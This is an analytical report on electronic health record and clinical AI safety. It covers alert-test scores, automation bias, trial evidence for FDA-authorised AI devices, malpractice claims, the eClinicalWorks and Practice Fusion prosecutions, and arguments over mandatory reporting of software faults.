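*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) covers ten years of safety test results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so about a third of the dangerous orders in the test still went through without a warning. In 2018, hospitals scored 85.6% on basic checks, such as whether two drugs interact, but only 46.1% on checks that also depend on the patient's diagnosis, blood results or age.

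These hospitals volunteered for the test, and Classen and colleagues suspect that others would do worse. The number of hospitals taking it also grew from 157 to 1,812, so the two averages come from largely different groups.

One possible reason the systems miss so much is that the software lacks the necessary rules. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, examined this using Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug rules that hospitals connect to their record systems. They ran the test on the database with every alert switched on, then compared its score with those of hospitals that used it.

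| Dangerous order | All alerts on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Two drugs that do the same job | 100% | 75% |
| Two drugs that interact | 100% | 78% |
| Excessive single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
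| All categories | 94% | 65.7% |

On average, hospitals' systems warned about 81.2% of the orders that could have killed a patient, with individual hospitals ranging from 0% to 100%. The database with every alert turned on caught all of those orders.

So most of the rules were available, but hospitals had turned them off or set them up so that they didn't work. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Co and colleagues also cite 2024 results for groups of hospitals that shared a record system and drug database. In one group of 16 hospitals, scores ranged from 26% to 89%.

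Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and the comparison somewhat favors the product. With every alert on, doctors would see far more warnings than any hospital would tolerate, and the few control orders can't show how many would be needless in an ordinary week. Hospitals switch alerts off partly because of alert fatigue. In some cases they have a better solution, making the dangerous order impossible. Vincristine, a cancer drug, must never be injected around the spinal cord, and some hospitals removed that route from the menu. This may explain why hospitals did better than the database on wrong-route orders.

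Co and colleagues report that more recent scores average about 75%. To meet Leapfrog's standard, a hospital must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through the computer and get warnings for at least 60% of the test's dangerous orders, according to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026). A hospital can therefore pass while its software misses up to two in five of them. The share of hospitals that met the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025.

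A high score also doesn't guarantee that patients' charts contain the right facts. Hospitals did so well on allergies that the test no longer includes them. Yet the software in the invented penicillin case might have scored 100% on allergies, because whoever set up the test's fictitious patients would have typed each allergy into the proper field. Co and colleagues describe the same weakness in warnings about drugs that can harm a fetus. The databases contain the rules, but most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in patients' records.

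Co and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of preventable drug injuries was 43% lower for every five-point increase in the score. Hospitals that score well probably do other things well too, so the software may not account for the whole difference. The figure is also implausible when applied to larger increases. The average score rose by 11.7 points between 2009 and 2018, which at that rate would have cut preventable drug injuries by almost three quarters. A drop that large would surely have shown up in other studies of patient harm.

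### What a missing warning costs

A test score is calculated as if the hospital had no decision aid for any order the aid misses. Experiments on automation bias suggest that an aid that misses an order can be worse than having no aid.

The medical students tested by Lyell and colleagues missed 49% of prescribing errors without an aid and 78% when the aid failed to warn them. Suppose that an aid catches a share *c* of dangerous orders, and that doctors let through a share *m* of the orders it flags. The share of errors missed is then:

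(*c* × *m*) + (1 − *c*) × 78%

If doctors act on every correct warning, an aid must catch more than 37% of dangerous orders to be better than no aid. The average hospital in the Medi-Span study caught 36.1% of orders that conflicted with the diagnosis and 22% of those unsuitable for the patient's age. An aid that catches 60%, Leapfrog's minimum, is better than no aid only if doctors let through fewer than about 30% of the errors it flags. In the Seoul emergency department, doctors overrode 15 of 28 useful alerts.

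This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines results from students in a simulation with data on orders in American hospitals. An overridden alert also does not always lead to an error, since a pharmacist may catch the mistake. Experienced doctors may know that their system never checks for age, in which case the absence of an alert would not reassure them. Still, the calculation suggests that a partly working aid can be worse than none, and that doctors should at least know which checks are switched off.

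Wrong advice can also make decisions worse. False warnings led the same students to leave out safe drugs. In Dratsch's experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of mammograms after a correct suggestion but only 46% after a wrong one. If they trusted every product equally, their accuracy would fall by 3.6 percentage points for each 10-point fall in the accuracy of the suggestions. A hospital that buys an image-reading program therefore needs to know how its own radiologists perform with it, as well as how accurate the program is alone.

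### How few AI devices have outcome trials

Researchers have tested very few AI devices in a way that would show whether patients benefit. In a study published in August 2026, Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues searched for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
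| A published article | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial of patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. Most of the other trials (28 of the 34) measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for these outcomes. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, only three had a registered trial of any kind.

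The count of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials by following links in the FDA's summaries of each device, and used an automated search to look for published studies. They could easily have missed trials that began after a device reached the market or were registered outside the United States. The count is therefore better evidence of how little was known when the FDA authorised the devices than of how much is known now. It also doesn't show whether patients in the three trials did better.

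In an earlier count with similar results, Lin and colleagues found only six randomised trials in the FDA's summaries for 691 AI devices. Where the summaries gave the number of participants, the median was 300. Most of the studies that described their data had used existing records.

A study of 300 people may be large enough to estimate accuracy, but it can easily miss a rare danger. If none of the 300 comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%:

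3 ÷ 300 = 1%

This is a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval when a study finds no cases. For a device used on a million patients, that result would be compatible with up to 10,000 injuries.

Accuracy may be a poor substitute for evidence about patient outcomes. Developers may argue that a patient can hardly be worse off if the doctor has a better reading of the scan, but the automation bias experiments are one reason to doubt this. Another is that software can perform much worse in use than its buyers expected. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis score from the company Epic, used at more than half of American hospitals, that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all inpatients. If 7% of inpatients had sepsis, which is plausible, about one in eight of the patients flagged would have had it.

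Randomised studies of newer tools often don't involve real patients. The diagnostic copilot study of September 2026, for example, used simulated consultations. In a simulation, researchers can control what the tool gets wrong and see whether the doctor notices, without endangering anyone. But even an excellent result would not show how the tool affects patient outcomes.

### Where incident reports and experiments disagree

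Wrong doses and duplicate orders appear as persistent problems in both error reports and simulated tests. They were among the most common categories in the 2,522 medication error reports that two pharmacists reviewed for *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*. In the simulated tests, hospitals' systems gave no warning for about a fifth of excessive doses and a quarter of duplicates.

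Orders that never reached the right place were another of the most common categories in those reports. The simulated test ends when the prescriber sees a response on the screen, so it can't detect this fault. A hospital that catches every dangerous order in the test could still be losing real orders on the way to the pharmacy.

The two kinds of evidence seem to disagree more sharply about whether the computer does more harm than good. Incident reports describe many ways in which order entry fails, while Bates and colleagues found that serious errors fell by more than half. Both can be true because, as paper errors disappear, a larger share of the remaining errors will involve the computer, and staff may blame it more often even though their patients are safer.

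In Pittsburgh, by contrast, incident reports probably missed an increase in deaths that became visible only when somebody counted them. About 21 more transferred children died than expected from the earlier death rate, but all of them were ill enough to need specialist care. A nurse who saw a drug arrive ten minutes late would have had little reason to think the delay had caused a particular child's death, and might not have filed a report.

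Counting deaths would not reveal the broken amiodarone alert at Brigham and Women's. The patients who missed a thyroid test were few and scattered, and most would have survived, so their injuries would not noticeably change the hospital's averages.

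## What malpractice claims and prosecutions show

A patient who fell ill because the amiodarone alert failed could have sued, but only after learning that a thyroid test had been due and finding a lawyer willing to argue that missing it caused the illness. Few injured patients get that far. Insurers keep files on the claims of those who do, and researchers have searched these files for injuries in which a computer played a part.

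### How an insurer codes a claim

*Analysis of Closed Claims Among All Medical Specialties* (Kusumoto, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes how The Doctors Company, one of the two largest malpractice insurers in the United States, reviews claims after they close. Specially trained nurses mark the factors that contributed to each claim, using a list from CRICO, which insures Harvard's medical community. The list has 13 broad categories, including communication, clinical judgement and electronic health records. The nurses also grade the injury on a nine-point scale, where 6 or above is high severity, and record whether the insurer paid. The Doctors Company paid in 31% of the 21,201 claims that closed between 2010 and 2019. Kusumoto and colleagues warn that a claim is not evidence of substandard care.

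A count of malpractice claims coded as involving the electronic health record (EHR) may overstate the software's role. Krevat, Samuel and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings*, studied 238 claims from CRICO's database that coders had linked to both a diagnosis and the EHR. Two doctors read a summary of each claim. They thought the EHR might have contributed to a diagnostic error in 122 claims (51%), ruled it out in 44 and could not tell in 33. The other 39 turned out not to be about diagnosis. Because the doctors saw only summaries, they could have missed some links.

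### Why claims are severe and late

American lawyers who represent injured patients usually take a share of whatever they win, so they need to expect enough money from a case to cover its costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that software contributes to 10,000 minor injuries and 100 severe ones, and that one in 1,000 minor injuries and one in ten severe ones lead to a claim. There will be ten claims of each kind, so half the claims will be about severe harm, although only about 1% of the injuries were severe.

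The patient also needs proof. Guarino and Tremont explain in *The Critical Role of Clinical Documentation in Medical Liability* that record systems keep an audit trail, which shows when someone edited a note and what it contained before. Some errors are therefore easy to demonstrate. In *EHRs Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits*, Ranum describes a 38-year-old man who had normal results at a check-up and came back three months later short of breath and dizzy. The doctor ordered no tests, and five days later the man died of a blood clot in the lungs. The note of the second visit was identical to the first, including the old vital signs and spelling mistakes. An alert that never appeared would usually leave no such trace in the chart.

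Claims also take four to five years from filing to resolution, according to the North Bay Business Journal's *Electronic health records can increase malpractice risks*. The claims in Krevat's study closed between 2015 and 2021, but some of the losses dated from as early as 1987. Closed claims therefore involve software that hospitals may since have replaced, so they are a poor way to learn about a new product.

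### What the main series found

In *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims*, Graber, Siegal and colleagues (2019) found that 248 of the cases CRICO coded in 2012 and 2013, fewer than 1%, involved health IT. Most began with a medication error (31%), a complication of treatment (31%) or a diagnostic error (28%). More than 80% involved moderate or severe harm, compared with about 5% of the failures found in the ten-year search of staff reports from England and Wales. The way claims are selected could explain most of that gap.

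Outpatient care accounted for 146 of Graber's cases (59%), so claims cover care that hospital incident reports mostly leave out. In a later series covering 2011 to 2015, CRICO's *Malpractice Risks Associated with Electronic Health Records* puts the outpatient share at 55%. Harm was high-severity in 39% of outpatient cases, 45% of inpatient cases and 57% of emergency department cases. In one case, a doctor received an allergy alert for amoxicillin, ordered it anyway, and the patient reacted. In another, the box for the patient's complaint was too small for "sudden onset chest pain w/burning epigastric pain", so the record contained only "epigastric pain". The patient later had a cardiac event.

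Graber and colleagues concluded that the likelihood of harm depended more on the patient's situation than on the type of error. This is hard to reconcile with the English and American findings that problems with how people use the systems are more dangerous than technical ones. But claims are weak evidence on this question because nearly all of them involve an injury, leaving few harmless errors for comparison.

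The Doctors Company has analysed its own claims at least three times. *EHR-related Claims Involve Design Issues, Entry Errors, Alert Fatigue* (2017) gives the counts for the first two series. Troxel, in *System Dangers*, gives the split between use problems and technical problems for the first series, and ECRI's *Are Medical Liability Claims for EHR-Related Errors Rising?* (2017) gives it for the second. The third series, analysed by Ranum, overlaps the first two.

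| Claims closed | EHR-related claims | Share of all claims | Use problems | Technical problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to June 2014 | 97 | 0.9% | 64% | 42% |
| July 2014 to December 2016 | 66 | 1.6% | 58% | 50% |
| 2010 to 2018 | 216 | 1.1% | 60% | 48% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims involved both kinds of problem. In all three series, the EHR was usually a contributing factor rather than the main cause.

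Ranum reports that EHR-related claims rose from seven in 2010 to an average of 22.5 a year in 2017 and 2018. Much of that increase must come from doctors adopting these systems. The rise may have ended by 2016, since 66 claims in 30 months is about 26 a year, which is already above the later average. But the counts are too inconsistent to be sure. The Hospitalist reports that the company's earlier analysis found two EHR-related claims from 2007 to 2010, while Ranum counts seven for 2010 alone. The company may have recoded old claims or changed its definition.

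Use problems outnumber technical ones in every series of malpractice claims, whereas researchers found more technical problems in MAUDE and in the files of England's IT safety team. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* reports a similar balance in CRICO's claims, with use problems in about two-thirds and technical problems in 40% to 60%. Malpractice insurers mostly defend clinicians, so their files probably contain a lot about what the doctor did and little about how the software worked.

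The balance between use and technical problems also depends on how claims are categorized. The Doctors Company counted 27 claims about hybrid records or conversion to an EHR as use problems. It counted 14 claims about fragmented records as technical problems, including one in which staff had split a surgical patient's record between paper and computer. If the coders had treated the 27 as technical, the totals could have changed from 129 use claims and 104 technical claims to 102 and 131.

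Alerts played a part in fewer claims than one might expect from the incident reports. A missing or failed alert contributed to 15 of the 216 claims (7%), and the way users handled alerts, including alert fatigue, contributed to five (2%).

A newer analysis of CRICO's database, now called Candello, covers 66,617 cases closed between 2014 and 2023. Tremont reports in *Medication Errors and Malpractice* that a medication error was the main allegation in 4,114 of them (6%). Of those cases, 31% involved a death, compared with 22% of the others. Tremont names alert fatigue as a recurring weakness but does not say how many cases involved software, so the analysis cannot be used to update Graber's figure.

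### Claims about AI tools

Nobody has yet published a comparable series on AI. Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* (2025) reports that claims involving AI tools rose by 14% from 2022 to 2024, mostly in radiology, oncology and cardiology. It takes the figure from internal insurer data and gives no counts, so the increase could be as small as from seven claims to eight.

*Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes Mello and Guha's study of 51 court cases over physical injuries blamed on AI or other software. Most concerned defective or malfunctioning software, such as a program that a hospital had failed to update. In others, patients accused doctors of negligently relying on software, and some argued that the doctor should have ignored a wrong recommendation. The 51 cases are not divided into AI and ordinary software, and Guha found that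 the courts were not treating the two very differently.

Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, found no public malpractice cases involving AI scribes as of September. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer whom Brady interviewed, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Parties can settle before a case becomes public, and a claim over a note written in 2024 might not close until about 2030.

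AI claims may also be spread across insurers. *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the insurer Beazley's warning that one injury involving AI can lead to claims under malpractice, cyber, technology and general liability policies at once. Beazley sells a combined policy to digital health companies, so it has an interest in saying this. If Beazley is right, researchers who search only malpractice files will see part of the dispute, probably the part about the doctor.

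### eClinicalWorks and the sixteen drug codes

Unlike malpractice claims, which begin with an injured patient, two federal cases against EHR vendors began over money. They exposed problems that are missing from the published studies of incident reports.

After 2009, the US government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt EHRs, provided that an independent body had tested and certified the product. In *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, cheated on the test. The software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. According to the government, the company instead typed in just the 16 codes that the testers would use. The software would therefore have passed the test whether or not it could retrieve other drug codes.

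The government also alleged that the software did not reliably check for drug interactions or record orders for scans, and that its log of users' actions was inaccurate. An inaccurate log could hide other faults, because investigators and lawyers use such logs to reconstruct what happened to a patient.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the case in 2015 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The government took over the case and settled it in May 2017. Three founders shared liability with the company for $154.92 million, three other employees paid $80,000 between them, and Delaney received about $30 million. The company also agreed to five years of outside review of its software quality and to tell customers promptly about safety problems.

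In 2017, the electronic health record (EHR) vendor eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle a civil suit claiming that the government had paid for software that did not meet federal standards meant to protect patients. *Whistleblower lawsuit against eClinicalWorks settles for $155 million in ground-breaking case* (Phillips & Cohen, 2017), an announcement by lawyers for the whistleblower, Delaney, called it the first time the government had held an EHR vendor accountable for failing to meet such standards. The settlement included no finding of liability, and the announcement identifies no injured patient.

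### The alert a drug maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, faced criminal charges as well as civil claims. In January 2020 it admitted that it had asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million in return for creating an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours. The government did not name the manufacturer, but Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) cites a Reuters report that it was Purdue Pharma.

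According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the manufacturer's marketing department paid for the pain alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had promoted the alert as a good investment because doctors would prescribe more opioids. The company allegedly let sponsors choose the medical guidelines behind its alerts, set the criteria for when doctors would see them, and in some cases draft their text. A repost of an article from The Verge adds that a drop-down menu then listed treatment options, including a possible opioid prescription. It also cites a Bloomberg figure of about 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019. The number of prescriptions they changed is unknown, but if they affected one decision in 10,000, the total would be 23,000.

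In August 2019, five months before the settlement, Practice Fusion's owner, Allscripts, announced that it had set aside $145 million to resolve federal investigations of the company, according to ICD10monitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*. The federal prosecutor's office in Vermont, which had also worked on the eClinicalWorks case, ran the criminal investigation. The government's announcement does not mention a whistleblower or a doctor's complaint about the alert.

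Practice Fusion agreed to pay over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered allegations about 13 other sponsored alerts and about false statements to obtain certification. Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies but deferred the case on the condition that it publish documents about its conduct, report any evidence of kickbacks at other electronic health record vendors, and have an independent body approve every sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

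### What each source can detect

| Source | What has to happen first | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Someone notices a problem and files a report | Visible faults, near misses and hazards | Injuries that appear later or look like illness |
| Malpractice claims | A patient blames an injury on care and seeks money | Severe harm, missed diagnoses, outpatient care | Near misses, minor harm, new products |
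| Prosecutions | An insider or investigator finds evidence of fraud | Deliberate deception by a company | Honest mistakes, and how many patients were hurt |

Malpractice claims arrive late, but they are useful for finding missed diagnoses. Of the 122 claims that Krevat and colleagues confirmed, 87 involved a missed or delayed diagnosis as the outcome. When a test result goes missing, the staff involved may never learn of it, and the patient finds out months later from another doctor.

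*Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* compares the two sources at an Italian university hospital, which received 843 claims in eight years and 1,919 incident reports in two. The yearly average for reports was roughly nine times that for claims. The researchers applied a formula that insurers use to estimate claims that have not yet arrived, and concluded that unreported events were practically irrelevant. But the formula is based on how late reports arrive, so it cannot count events that are never reported. Record reviews also make the conclusion hard to believe, since staff at the Dutch hospitals had reported only 2% of the adverse events that reviewers found.

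### Why a biased alert looks normal

A doctor using Practice Fusion had no obvious reason to file a report about its pain alert. The patient was in pain, and opioids are a real treatment for some pain. The software had not crashed, and no dose was wrong. Advice on the screen was routine, because certified record systems must include decision aids. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, which would not cover an alert that was designed to increase opioid sales and did so.

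One doctor's prescriptions would not reveal the bias either. Suppose an alert raises the share of pain patients who get an extended-release opioid from 5% to 6%. A doctor with 100 such patients a year will write, on average, six prescriptions instead of five, and that number often varies by two through chance. Across 10,000 such doctors, the alert produces 10,000 extra prescriptions a year. If some of those patients become dependent, their doctors will attribute it to a known risk of the drug rather than to the alert.

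The methods that expose accidental alert failures would do little to expose deliberate bias. Researchers at Brigham and Women's found broken alerts by looking for sudden changes in daily alert counts, but an alert that is biased from its first day has no earlier, unbiased count for comparison. The Mayo Clinic looked for alerts that staff kept overriding. A persuasive alert would do well on that test and would seem more useful as it led to more prescriptions.

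A reviewer who read the rule and knew the medical evidence might have caught the problem, since the Justice Department found that the sponsored alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. People had set the criteria and written the text, so a reviewer could inspect both, although Bloomberg Law described the case as one of artificial intelligence. A machine-learning device or a chatbot may have no written rule to inspect, but a hospital could still switch off the advice for a randomly chosen half of its doctors and compare the two groups' prescriptions.

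## Should reporting be mandatory?

In both federal cases, the people who knew most about the software worked for the company that sold it. Yet an American company that sells record software does not have to tell a regulator when a fault in it injures a patient, unless the law treats the software as a medical device. Regulators, vendors and doctors have argued since at least 2010 about whether to extend the reporting requirement.

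### The proposals of 2010 and 2011

In February 2010 the FDA told a government hearing that in two years it had received 260 reports of health IT malfunctions that could have hurt patients. The reports included 44 injuries and six deaths. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, describes several of the malfunctions. Software for managing an operating room kept locking up during surgery, and staff had to re-enter the lost data, sometimes from a nurse's memory. Another system failed to display a patient's allergies properly because of software errors.

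All these reports were voluntary. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, offered three ways to go beyond voluntary reporting. The agency could make vendors register, report safety problems and correct them. It could add minimum quality standards. Or it could treat the software like any new medical device, with controls before it reached the market.

Vendors disagreed. Epic, which builds systems mainly for hospitals and large practices, told the hearing that regulation would not necessarily make records safer and might limit innovation. Cerner, a large competitor, supported mandatory reporting. It had already been reporting potential safety concerns to the FDA voluntarily. Voluntary reporting puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals do not report, because anyone who searches the database will find only that company's problems.

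David Blumenthal, the national coordinator for health IT, called the evidence from the 260 reports "anecdotal and fragmented" at best, according to MedCity News (2010). He was right that the reports could not show how common the injuries were. But a voluntary scheme that few people use will always produce fragmented evidence, so the poor quality of these reports is a weak argument against collecting better ones.

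In December, Shuren (2010) put the total number of reports since January 2008 at about 370. That is around 123 a year, compared with 130 a year before the hearing, so the publicity does not seem to have encouraged many more people to report. He also confirmed that the FDA regarded some health IT, including electronic health records, as medical devices but had chosen not to enforce the rules for them.

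Shuren was speaking to a committee of the Institute of Medicine. Its report, *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), released in November 2011, proposed different rules for vendors and users. Vendors would have to report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions, or face a penalty. Clinicians and hospitals would report voluntarily and in confidence, perhaps by clicking a button on the record screen. The committee thought such events were too frequent and too complex for mandatory reporting by users to be feasible.

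The committee also proposed an independent federal body, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, that would investigate the reports and publish its findings but have no power to punish anyone. One of its examples was a pharmacy system that accepts only 100 characters of a note, although the record system lets the doctor type 125. Each hospital would see an occasional wrongly filled order, and only someone who compared reports from several hospitals would be likely to find the mismatch.

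The committee wanted the health secretary to direct the FDA to regulate record systems only if the other measures failed. Most members worried that device law suited finished products better than software that keeps changing, and that the agency lacked the staff. One member disagreed and wanted the FDA to regulate health IT immediately, as a device in the highest-risk class.

### The safety centre that Congress would not fund

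Congress did not create the investigator. In April 2014 the FDA, ONC and the Federal Communications Commission proposed a public-private Health IT Safety Center, a milder measure that would bring vendors, hospitals and researchers together to study the evidence. ONC asked for $5 million to start it.

In a January 2015 memo, lawyers at the Congressional Research Service concluded that the 2009 law on electronic records appeared to rule out any regulatory role for the Health IT Safety Center, and that ONC could not run even a clearinghouse without explicit permission from Congress. Andrew Gettinger, the ONC official in charge, replied that nobody was proposing a regulator and that the memo had missed part of ONC's authority, according to Health Data Management's *Lack of Funds from Congress Leaves Health IT Safety Center in Limbo*.

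In July 2015 a task force of safety researchers, vendors, hospitals and patient advocates produced the plan for the centre, ONC's *Health IT Safety Center Roadmap* (2015). A month later ONC renamed the centre a "Safety Collaboratory" and promised that it would not investigate incidents, conduct surveillance or collect data directly. Health Data Management's *Embattled Health IT Safety Center Gets New Name* reports that Congress had by then refused to fund the centre in two successive budgets.

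Cost was probably not the main obstacle. The roadmap estimated that the centre would cost $17.8 million to $20.6 million over five years. The government was planning to spend as much as $27 billion, more than a thousand times that, on helping doctors and hospitals buy record systems. The concessions also removed most of the centre's value, because a centre that could not receive or investigate reports would do little of what the committee had wanted in 2011.

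### What the Cures Act exempts

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 moved further from mandatory reporting. It excluded record functions that do the job of a paper chart from the legal definition of a device, if they meet certain conditions. That largely ruled out the committee's fallback. The Act also exempted decision aids that meet four criteria. The FDA can still regulate an exempt function as a device, but only after formally finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.

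The FDA illustrates the criteria with a score that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) discusses this example.

| Criterion for exemption | Does the heart-risk score meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from monitoring equipment | Yes. It uses separate readings and a finished test result, not a continuous trace |
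| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Yes |
| It supports a health professional or gives one recommendations about a patient's care | Doubtful. In 2022 the FDA treated any risk score for a specific disease as too definite an output |
| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and so does not rely primarily on it | Yes, if the vendor explains the inputs and the method well enough |

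The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version. The agency deleted its statement that risk scores fail the third criterion, but it did not say that they meet it. Instead, it does not intend to enforce device law against scores like this one. For the vendor, this has the same effect as meeting the criterion, except that the FDA can reverse the policy without new legislation.

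Small changes to the score would bring it back under regulation. A version that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours needs FDA review, and so does one that uses genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA has not said where it draws the line between "the next 24 hours" and "future".

The new policy also covers software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Vendors can describe their methods in less detail than before. The FDA now addresses automation bias under the fourth criterion, where it considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. A doctor with minutes to act has little time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA notes that device rules can still apply to software for patients or caregivers, because the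 exemption covers only advice to professionals.

The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger advise companies on FDA law and think the agency has sometimes been too strict about low-risk software. But they also ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

The fourth criterion is a weak safeguard against faulty code. In England's QRISK2 error of 2016, one record system miscalculated a published, well-understood formula for some patients. A doctor could have read a perfect description of the method without noticing the error. An American vendor that made the same mistake in an unregulated score would have no enforceable duty to report it to the FDA. The allergy alert in the invented penicillin case would probably be exempt too, because it gives the doctor both the warning and the reason for it.

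### The clauses that silenced users

The same law did adopt one of the Institute of Medicine committee's recommendations, on vendors' contracts. Some standard contracts had barred customers from sharing information about the product, and a hospital that shared a screenshot of a dangerous display risked a claim that it had breached confidentiality or infringed the vendor's intellectual property. The committee considered such restrictions the most critical barrier to patient safety and transparency, although it admitted that there was little evidence of their effect. Many customers, especially small ones, did not know they had agreed to them.

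Under the Cures Act and the rules ONC issued in 2020, a vendor that wants government certification for its record software cannot restrict what users say about the software's safety, security or ease of use. Users have the strongest protection when they report injuries and hazards to government agencies, accrediting bodies or PSOs. Vendors may limit some other disclosures, for example to protect intellectual property, but they can no longer ban screenshots altogether.

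This allows users to speak but does not require anyone to do so. It also binds only companies with certified products, so it may not cover a company that sells only an AI scribe. Some faults also go unreported for reasons within hospitals. The committee noted that, after a long and expensive purchase, staff may fear that reporting a fault will look like criticism of the managers who chose the system.

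### How much a duty could reveal

Audits suggest that requiring clinicians to report errors would only partly solve under-reporting, which is the usual argument for making reporting mandatory. If a law had made staff at the two Australian children's hospitals report every potentially serious prescribing error they noticed, the share reported would have risen from 1.1% to 26%. That would be a large improvement, but three quarters of the errors would still have gone unreported because staff had not noticed them.

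A law does not guarantee reports either. Colorado's mandatory programme received very few at first, and the inspector general's latest review found that hospitals had reported only a third of the events they had captured and were required to report to an outside body. Someone has to check compliance, because hospitals have little to fear from not reporting an event if the only evidence of it is in their own files.

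The case for mandatory reporting is much stronger for vendors, because the same fault in their software can occur at many hospitals. Suppose 500 hospitals use a product with a fault that visibly affects one patient at each hospital every five years (these figures are invented). Staff at any one hospital will probably think it a freak event, but it happens 100 times a year across all 500. Even if hospitals tell the vendor about only one case in ten, the vendor hears of ten a year, which should be enough to start an inquiry.

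Those ten reports would be much less useful if they were scattered among the 81 PSOs that existed in August 2011. If each report were equally likely to go to any PSO, there would be a 56% chance that no PSO received more than one. Real PSOs differ greatly in size, so a large one would be more likely to receive several, but the committee had the same concern when it recommended a single body to collect and analyse reports.

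A vendor may also have a commercial reason to keep quiet about safety problems. The Justice Department made eClinicalWorks promise to tell customers about them promptly, which suggests that companies can't be relied on to do so otherwise. Some faults also recur in different vendors' products. The committee's example was the "adjacency error", in which a doctor picks penicillamine from a menu instead of penicillin, the item next to it. A vendor that redesigns its menu after such an error doesn't have to tell its competitors why.

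MAUDE is the best test of what compulsory reports from companies achieve. Its reports are too late, incomplete and miscoded to be used for calculating rates, but researchers have learned from them what can go wrong. To classify these reports, Magrabi and colleagues needed four new categories for software faults that were missing from staff reports. Another example is the heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm during heart attacks. Five customers had the same misunderstanding, and no single hospital was likely to see all five cases.

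Mandatory reporting has been less successful as an early warning. In one study, researchers could find neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice for about half of the AI devices that manufacturers had recalled. Mandatory reporting therefore seems to improve knowledge of the kinds of failure that occur, but it doesn't reliably show which product will fail next. For most exempt software, nobody has even that much information.

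### Blame, volume, poor data and cost

Opponents of compulsory reporting fear that people who expect punishment will hide what they can. Under the confidential aviation scheme, the regulator promises not to use a report against the person who filed it. In many circumstances, it also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it properly. But the scheme does not accept reports of accidents, so it offers no evidence about how candid people would be after someone has been hurt.

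The Department of Veterans Affairs had two systems that accepted reports of both close calls and actual harm. One was internal, and NASA ran the other as an outlet for staff who did not trust the first. Neither punished people who reported. Over ten years the internal system received more than 1,000 reports for every one that reached NASA. Convenience must explain some of the difference, but the internal office also drew up plans to fix problems and carried them out, which NASA's scheme did not. So confidentiality may be necessary, but staff probably also care whether a report leads to action.

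Requiring vendors to report would not threaten the nurse directly, but it could do so indirectly, because several manufacturers in MAUDE denied any malfunction and attributed the event to the user. An investigator who had the hospital's account as well as the company's could correct for this, which is one reason to want both.

The volume of reports is a difficulty. Researchers looking for late reports examined 4.4 million device reports that had arrived over 40 months, or about 110,000 a month, and the earlier search for health IT found that fewer than one report in a thousand was relevant. A vendor could send fewer reports by combining all complaints about one fault, but when manufacturers filed summary reports, thousands of events disappeared from the count. A better rule might require one report for each fault, with a running total of the patients affected.

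Mandatory reporting could also make the data worse. People who file only because the law requires it can write very little, and manufacturers have often selected "insufficient information". The best accounts of software faults came from the VA office's investigations. Two hundred investigations of that quality would probably reveal more than 20,000 forms, so funding investigators matters at least as much as requiring reports.

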